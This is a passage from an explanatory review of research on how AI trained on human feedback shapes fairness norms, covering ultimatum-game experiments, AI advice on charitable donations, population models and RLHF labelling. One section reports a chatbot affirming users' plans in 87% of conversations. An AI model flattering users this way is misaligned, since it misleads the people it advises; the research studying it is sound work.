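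An AI can also affect how people treat each other without teaching them any norm. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,425 participants in total, on people who had just received an unfair share of something from either an AI or a human. In the first experiment, people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less likely than those whom a human had treated unfairly to pay to punish an unfair human in a later, unrelated decision.

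Zhang, Kyung and colleagues think the effect arises because people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfair act, which leaves them with less desire to punish injustice afterwards. They found the effect again in their last experiment, which used real incentives and placed the unfair act and the later decision in different contexts. The change of context makes it less likely that participants simply carried a way of playing from one game to the next.

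The AI may have made people more indifferent, but the two groups would differ in the same way if unfair treatment by a human made people angrier and more willing to punish the next offender. The finding is also about punishment, and someone who punishes less may still think the behaviour just as wrong.

An AI's advice may also affect how harshly people punish those who received it. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people punished selfish decisions more harshly if the decision-maker had been advised to be generous, and more leniently if the advice had been to be selfish. The source of the advice, AI or human, did not affect the punishment.

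### Advice that left donations unchanged

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the fourth link, from an experiment with real donations. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They randomly assigned participants to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. The final sample of 572 included the advisers.

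Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than human advisers, by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation on both measures. The AI was also more sycophantic, affirming what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This supports the finding by Cheng and colleagues with a better comparison, because much of their human data came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative.

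Yet donations did not differ statistically significantly. They averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice.

The evidence that AI advice made no difference is fairly weak. People who had talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than people who received no advice, with a 95% interval from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more. A Bayesian analysis found the data only 2.4 times as likely if the advice had no effect as if it had one. The evidence that AI and human advice had the same effect is stronger, with a corresponding figure of 5.2. An analysis that accounted for what people had planned to give before the conversation also found no reliable difference between the two kinds of advice.

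The AI's recommendations help explain the result. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model seems to have adapted to the people it was talking to.

This is a problem for the third link, because the offers and punishments researchers record from a model on its own may not be what users see when they talk to it. If a chatbot mostly agrees with each user, it can't easily move them all towards one norm. In the loop model, the system's threshold would then match each person's own, leaving no gap for the person to close. Users might still become more certain of their initial views, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

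Those experiments and the donation study asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that did not, while Maier and colleagues let a commercial chatbot behave as it normally would. People may also find it easier to rate themselves as less willing to apologize than to change a decision about money. A chat of about four minutes is also a brief exposure, and giving to charity is different from refusing an unfair split.

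Other studies involving money have had mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite one in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. In another they cite, human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did. The donation study is a good reason to doubt that people readily adopt a chatbot's generosity, but it doesn't show that AI advice never affects what they do with money.

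### Fairness in mixed populations

People's fairness norms might also change because the machines they deal with make fairness more or less profitable, even if the machines never give advice. Researchers have explored this possibility with mathematical models of populations that mix people and machines.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models 100 human proposers and 100 human responders in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers either 50% or 10% of the sum, and a responder either accepts either offer or insists on 50%. People tend to copy others in their own role who earn more, and occasionally switch strategies at random. Some of the AI agents are proposers that always offer half, and others are responders that always refuse 10%.

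A fair proposer earns 0.5 in every game. A proposer who offers 10% earns 0.9, but only from responders who accept it, so if s is the share who do, her average is 0.9s. The low offer pays better as long as

0.9s > 0.5, or s > 5/9

Strict AI responders lower s, which makes low offers less profitable. Once nearly all proposers are fair, strict and lenient responders earn the same, so people can come to copy the strict AI responders.

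Generous AI proposers work less well because they give responders no reason to become stricter. A responder who will accept 10% never earns less than a strict one, and she earns more whenever she meets a selfish human.

The number of AI agents needed to make both human groups fair depends on how strongly people tend to copy higher earners. If they copy almost at random, a single strict AI responder is enough. If they nearly always copy whoever earns more, it takes about 58, and generous AI proposers alone have no effect. An AI proposer that offers half only to responders who would refuse less works better than strict responders or generous proposers, because it lets strict human responders earn more. But Song and colleagues assume that this AI has advance information about what each responder will accept.

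The same arithmetic suggests that lenient AI responders could do harm. Suppose that half of 100 human responders refuse low offers. Proposers who make low offers then earn 0.45 on average, less than those who make fair offers. If 50 AI responders that accept anything join them, two-thirds of all responders accept low offers, and proposers who make them earn 0.6, more than those who make fair offers. GPT-5 mini, with its average threshold of 0.2%, would be such a responder. People who teach an AI to turn down $3, as in the 2025 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, would help prevent this.

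*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) reports a less encouraging result from a model in which everyone plays both roles and can choose any offer and any threshold. The artificial agents estimate the lowest offer each person will accept and offer exactly that, so people with higher thresholds earn more from them. The agents are also more likely to accept generous offers.

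In simulations where a tenth of people's interactions were with artificial agents, the population could end up in any of three states, depending partly on where it started. In one, people became fair to everyone, and in another they became as selfish as they would have been without the agents. In the third, they made fair offers that the artificial agents would accept, but demanded so much that they rejected all offers from other people. Cimpeanu and Stewart call this an unintended consequence of trying to encourage fairness. The third state disappeared when they set the agents to expect about half of the sum.

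Both models depend on people copying whoever earns more, which is a large assumption because many people in real games give up money for reasons of fairness, and people follow an AI's diagnosis even after noticing its mistakes. The models also do not cover the first two links, because the researchers fix the AI agents' rules in advance and no agent learns from feedback. The models show how a machine's behaviour could spread through a population, wherever that behaviour came from.

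### Closing the loop

None of these studies has traced a fairness norm all the way from people to a trained system and back to people. The training experiments measure the feedback people give, the tests of language models measure the models' output, and the advice experiments measure how people respond to advice, but each uses a different system and a different task. Combining their results means assuming that the same kind of shift carries over from each stage to the next, which the donation study gives reason to doubt.

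A full test would randomly assign people to two groups that answer the same ultimatum offers. Only one group would know that an AI is learning from its answers. The researchers would train one system on each group's answers. New participants would then interact with one of the two systems, without knowing how it was trained, and afterwards play an ordinary game with a human. They would also rate accepting and rejecting each offer in the Krupka–Weber task, and their answers would train the next pair of systems. A third group would interact with a human who follows the same rule as the stricter system, to test whether the influence is specific to AI.

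Such an experiment could easily miss a real effect. In the loop model, one round moves people by 5 cents. If their thresholds vary with a standard deviation of $1.50, as in an earlier example, the researchers would need about 14,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could test just the fourth link with far fewer people by giving one system a threshold of $2 and the other $4. If people moved 10% of the way towards their system's threshold, the groups would end up 20 cents apart, and about 880 people per group would be enough. Finding no difference between groups of that size would be fairly good evidence that people move less than the model assumes, at least after a single encounter.

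## Which answers an AI system should learn from

If people refuse an offer of $3 out of $10 when they are training an AI but accept it when they are not, a developer has to decide which answer the AI should copy. The better choice depends on what the AI will be used for and who loses money when it refuses an offer.

### The case for each answer

In the invented figures from earlier, 75 of 100 people accept $3 in the ordinary game, and 40 of 100 accept it while training an AI. Suppose an AI answers $3 offers for another 100 people like them and gives everyone the majority's answer. If it learned from baseline behaviour, it accepts, and 25 people get a deal they would have turned down. If it learned from the training answers, it refuses, and 75 people each lose $3 they would have taken. This is a strong argument for using baseline behaviour, because it is the better guide to what people will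 accept.

Treiman and colleagues (2025) see a related problem in the training answers. They say these answers embed people's biases into AI, which makes it harder to build AI that makes optimal decisions. In their game, the optimal decision is the one that earns the most money, so their criticism is weaker if the developer wants the AI to pursue a different goal.

The case for the training answer is that a machine applies it as a policy. A woman who refuses one $3 offer gives up $3 to punish one stranger, but a machine that refuses every $3 offer gives proposers a reason to stop making them. The people it represents earn more from this policy if more than three in four proposers respond by offering $4, or more than three in five by offering $5. She could sensibly take the $3 herself and still want the machine to refuse it, much as a driver who speeds might vote for a lower speed limit.

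The training answers are weak evidence that people endorse such a policy, though, because refusing cost the 2023 trainers only cents and they had to guess how the AI would learn.

Developers may also have reason to trust neither answer yet. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should find out whether the feedback records preferences at all before they combine it. Some people answer without having any opinion, and others make one up on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A genuine preference should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2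 points on a 100-point scale.

The woman who accepts $3 and then refuses it was answering two different questions, because only her second answer could affect a machine, even though she looks inconsistent by this standard. A developer could ask different people each question twice, some weeks apart. If people usually repeat their answers to both, there are two fairly stable preferences to choose between. If they waver on one, that answer deserves less weight. The check requires extra questions, and dropping people who waver means the machine learns only from those with firm opinions.

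### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A developer might try to avoid the choice by asking people only to describe each offer as fair or unfair, then adding a rule that the machine refuses the unfair ones. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this general approach in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it produces harsher verdicts than people reach when they judge directly.

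The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features. The pet policy, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. They then collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each policy and had 20 people on Mechanical Turk judge each item under each set of instructions.

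One group, which never saw the code, said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. The two methods should give the same result because each code depends only on its three features.

The group that judged only features produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The researchers also tested each item separately and found a statistically significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, 63% showed a significant difference.

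Some of the gap could come from accumulated mistakes. If people wrongly report each absent feature 5% of the time, they will report at least one of three absent features about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). But this can't explain the whole gap, because people who had read the code were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. A lack of context doesn't fully explain it either, because a third group, who knew what kind of setting they were judging for but not the rule, still gave different answers from the people who judged violations.

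Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a probability p that a dog counts as large. Let F be how bad she thinks it is to report a violation wrongly, and M how bad it is to miss one. She should report a violation if

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, she needs to be more than 50% sure. If a false accusation is twice as bad, she needs to be more than 67% sure. At 60%, she would call the dog large when asked for a fact but wouldn't say it broke the rule.

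Models trained on the feature labels predicted people's direct verdicts less accurately and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or throwing away 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training on direct verdicts instead improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

A machine that refuses every offer people call unfair would probably make the same kind of mistake, since people sometimes accept offers they consider unfair. But the study doesn't show that training answers are too harsh, because everyone in it was labelling items and it has no equivalent of the ordinary game. Its effect was also in the opposite direction, as having to reach a verdict made labellers more lenient towards whoever they were judging, while training an AI made responders stricter with proposers.

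In MIT's *Study*, a news article about the research, Balagopalan advises developers to "match the training context to the deployment context." For the $3 offer, developers would ask "Would you take this?" to train a machine that predicts people's choices, and "Should an assistant take this for you?" to train one that bargains for them.

Later research tests whether finished models distinguish such questions. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 697 scenarios about two equally qualified people, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalized group. In one version of each scenario, they asked who was likely to get something, such as a job interview, and in the other they asked who should get it. They scored each model by how much more often it treated the two people equally in the second version than in the first.

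Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, so both separated prediction from decision fairly well. GPT-5.5 barely separated them, averaging −0.14 when some of the prompts included an instruction to select one person and 0.02 without that instruction. This test examined models' answers rather than people's labels, so it was not a replication of the 2023 study. It suggests that a developer need not choose a single answer to the $3 offer, because one system could predict that most people would accept and still recommend refusing. But the separation is sensitive to wording. Removing one word from a simplified version of the prompts changed a model's average by as much as 0.46.

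### Treating an answer as a lesson

An algorithm could also take into account that a person is teaching. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out people's goals from their actions, usually assumes that they are simply doing a task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, examine what changes when people are trying to show a learner how to do it. (The first author is Mark Ho, not the Chien-Ju Ho of the ultimatum experiments, and the research dates from 2016.)

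In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Those showing a partner more often approached the goal in a way that ruled out the alternatives, on an average of 1.82 of three trials compared with 1.05 for the others. In the second experiment, 58 people crossed coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them points. People who were showing took detours over the safe colours and returned to squares they had already visited more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard algorithm not designed to account for teaching learned the value of the tiles better from these detours than from efficient routes.

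In Ho and colleagues' model, a teacher imagines a learner who takes her actions literally. P(θ | j) is the probability that this learner would assign to her true standard, θ, after seeing demonstration j. The teacher chooses j with a probability proportional to P(θ | j)^α, so a higher α means that she picks the clearest demonstration more reliably.

The same reasoning applies to splitting $10. Suppose the lowest offer a woman will accept is equally likely to be $3, $4 or $5, and a machine records her accepting $4. If the offer arrived by chance, her answer rules out $5 and leaves $3 and $4 equally likely.

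Now suppose she picked the $4 offer herself, from offers of $3, $4 and $5, to teach the machine what she will accept. If her minimum were $3, accepting $3 would have been a clearer lesson. A literal learner would give the right answer a probability of 1 after seeing her accept $3, 1/2 after $4 and 1/3 after $5. With α = 1, she would pick $4 with a probability of

(1/2) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 3/11

If her minimum were $4, accepting $3 would be a false lesson, so she would pick $4 with a probability of

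(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5

A learner that knows she is teaching can compare the two and put the chance that her minimum is $4 at (3/5) / (3/5 + 3/11), or about 69%. That leaves about a 31% chance that she would also take $3, compared with 50% if she was just playing.

Developers often can't tell whether a person was trying to teach the AI. In the consent experiments by Treiman and colleagues, most people agreed to AI training without reading what it involved, so a real dataset would probably mix people who are teaching with people who aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that when the machine might be wrong about this, it is safer to take people literally than to assume they are teaching, as long as the person and the machine have the same objective.

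A short argument shows why. Let V be the value of that shared outcome, with the person's behaviour listed first and the machine's assumption second. Then

V(teaching, literal) ≥ V(doing, literal) ≥ V(doing, teaching)

The first step holds because a good teacher chooses her actions to suit a literal learner, so she does at least as well as someone who isn't trying to teach. The second holds because a literal reading is the best response to someone who is only doing the task. A learner that mistakes a teacher for someone who is only doing the task therefore never does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake.

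This advice is useful for a learner that has to find out what one person wants, but it doesn't settle which fairness standard to copy. The teachers in the tile experiment knew which tiles were safe, and the researchers paid them for getting that across. They exaggerated, but what they taught was true. Nobody gave the ultimatum trainers a correct answer to teach. If a woman would take $3 herself but teaches the machine to insist on $4, she is teaching a different minimum rather than demonstrating her own more clearly. An algorithm could recognize this, but the developer would still have to decide which of the two minimums the machine should follow.

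### Collecting both kinds of answer

The most direct remedy is to ask some people who know that an AI is learning and others who don't, and to record which is which. The logistic choice model then needs only one extra term:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + k · t)))

t is 1 for people who know about the training and 0 for everyone else. With the invented figures, g is 1.10 and k is about −1.50. The developer can keep both sets of answers and set t to 0 to predict what people will accept from each other, or to 1 to see what they ask of a machine.

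Using the same k for every question would be a mistake, because trainers in the first 2023 experiment were stricter about unfair offers but not about fair ones. A correction based on $3 offers would distort the answers to $5 offers. A developer would need paired answers for each kind of question, which is manageable for questions about splitting money but much harder for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

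Labels can be cheap. Balagopalan and colleagues paid about $23,800 before tax for all of theirs, or about 5 cents per judgement, with 20 people judging each of 8,000 items under each of three sets of instructions. They paid slightly more for direct verdicts because those took longer. Expert judgements about kidneys or bail would cost far more.

Consent is the harder problem. People in the comparison group must not know that an AI is learning, but their answers help to train it once the developer uses them to correct the system. The developer could explain this afterwards and let people withdraw their data. That would be more honest than never telling them, but those who withdraw may have different views from those who stay.

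### Telling people what their answers will do

A developer could tell trainers exactly how the AI will use their answers, for example that it will respond to offers on behalf of strangers and copy what most trainers do. Trainers could then choose their answers with the real consequences in mind, which would make those answers much better evidence of the standards they endorse.

The same knowledge helps anyone who wants to manipulate the system. Lauren Treiman told WashU it was encouraging that her participants seemed to want to teach fairness, but that "other people might have different agendas." Landlords who know how a rent-setting AI learns could teach it that high rents are fair. The developer might also have to test whether people have read and understood the notice, which would take time and would lose some participants.

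Balagopalan and colleagues also recommend that the makers of datasets and models publish the questions they asked labellers, say which uses the answers suit, and warn that a model trained on factual labels may judge violations poorly. Writing this down takes little effort, but companies may not want to reveal how they collect their data. With a label such as "refused $3 while training an AI", the next developer would at least know that the answer might not describe ordinary behaviour.

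### Asking for the norm

A developer can ask people what an assistant should do, or have them guess other people's ratings in the Krupka–Weber task, instead of inferring a norm from choices. But the norm may be nearly neutral on the offers where a developer needs guidance. In Niszczota and Antoniou's study, people rated rejecting $3 as only barely appropriate, which gives little support for a machine that always refuses.

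People may also support a principle that they wouldn't pay for, and the developer still has to decide whose approval counts.

Asking a language model what people would approve of is cheaper than asking people, but less reliable. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tests models' predictions of how people do react, and how they should react, when someone breaks a norm. It uses F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For reactions from people with close ties to the norm-breaker, the average was 0.69 for what people do and 0.62 for what they should do. For weaker ties, it was 0.56 and 0.46. Models were therefore worse at predicting how people should react, which is the kind of question this remedy depends on.

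### Writing the rule down

A developer can also write the standard as a rule, such as "Do not accept less than $4 out of $10 for a user unless she has said she would take less." Anyone can read the rule and object to it, which is harder with a score learned from thousands of choices. If annotators all have to apply the same limit, it should also matter less how strict they are on a given day.

Developers often combine rules with feedback by giving annotators written guidelines and training the model on the annotators' choices. The model then learns the guidelines as the annotators understood them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research in which annotators had a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often disagreed. It also reports that interface design and other interventions can change the preferences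 people express. Better instructions could make feedback more useful, but they also give the developer more influence over what people appear to want.

Röttger and colleagues, whose work Balagopalan and colleagues discuss, distinguish instructions that invite annotators' own beliefs from instructions that ask everyone to apply the same guidelines. Inviting beliefs shows where annotators disagree about whether $3 is fair. Shared guidelines produce more uniform data, but a developer who uses only those may never learn that many annotators disagreed with the rule.

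The developer could instead have a language model apply the rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' judgements about violations followed both the text and the purpose of a rule, as people's judgements do. The wording of the instructions and the labels on the rating scale also affected the models' answers, but the pattern was still visible. Using a model saves the cost of annotators and avoids their reactions to being trainers, but it also gives people one less chance to notice that a rule has bad results.

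Outsiders can do little to check how any of this works in commercial systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, points out that companies keep this work closed, so nobody outside can measure whether a model follows the specification its annotators received. The book also lists as an open question how repeated labelling changes annotators' own preferences. Even if companies published the rules, a reader would still need to know how annotators applied them and what the model learned.

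The people who write the rule decide for every user who doesn't change it. In the invented example, 75 of the 100 people would rather take $3, but under the $4 rule they would get it only if they told the assistant. If 25 of them did, the other 50 would each lose $3 because of someone else's idea of fairness. Consulting the people a rule affects takes longer than having a company's staff write it, as the year-long food donation project showed.
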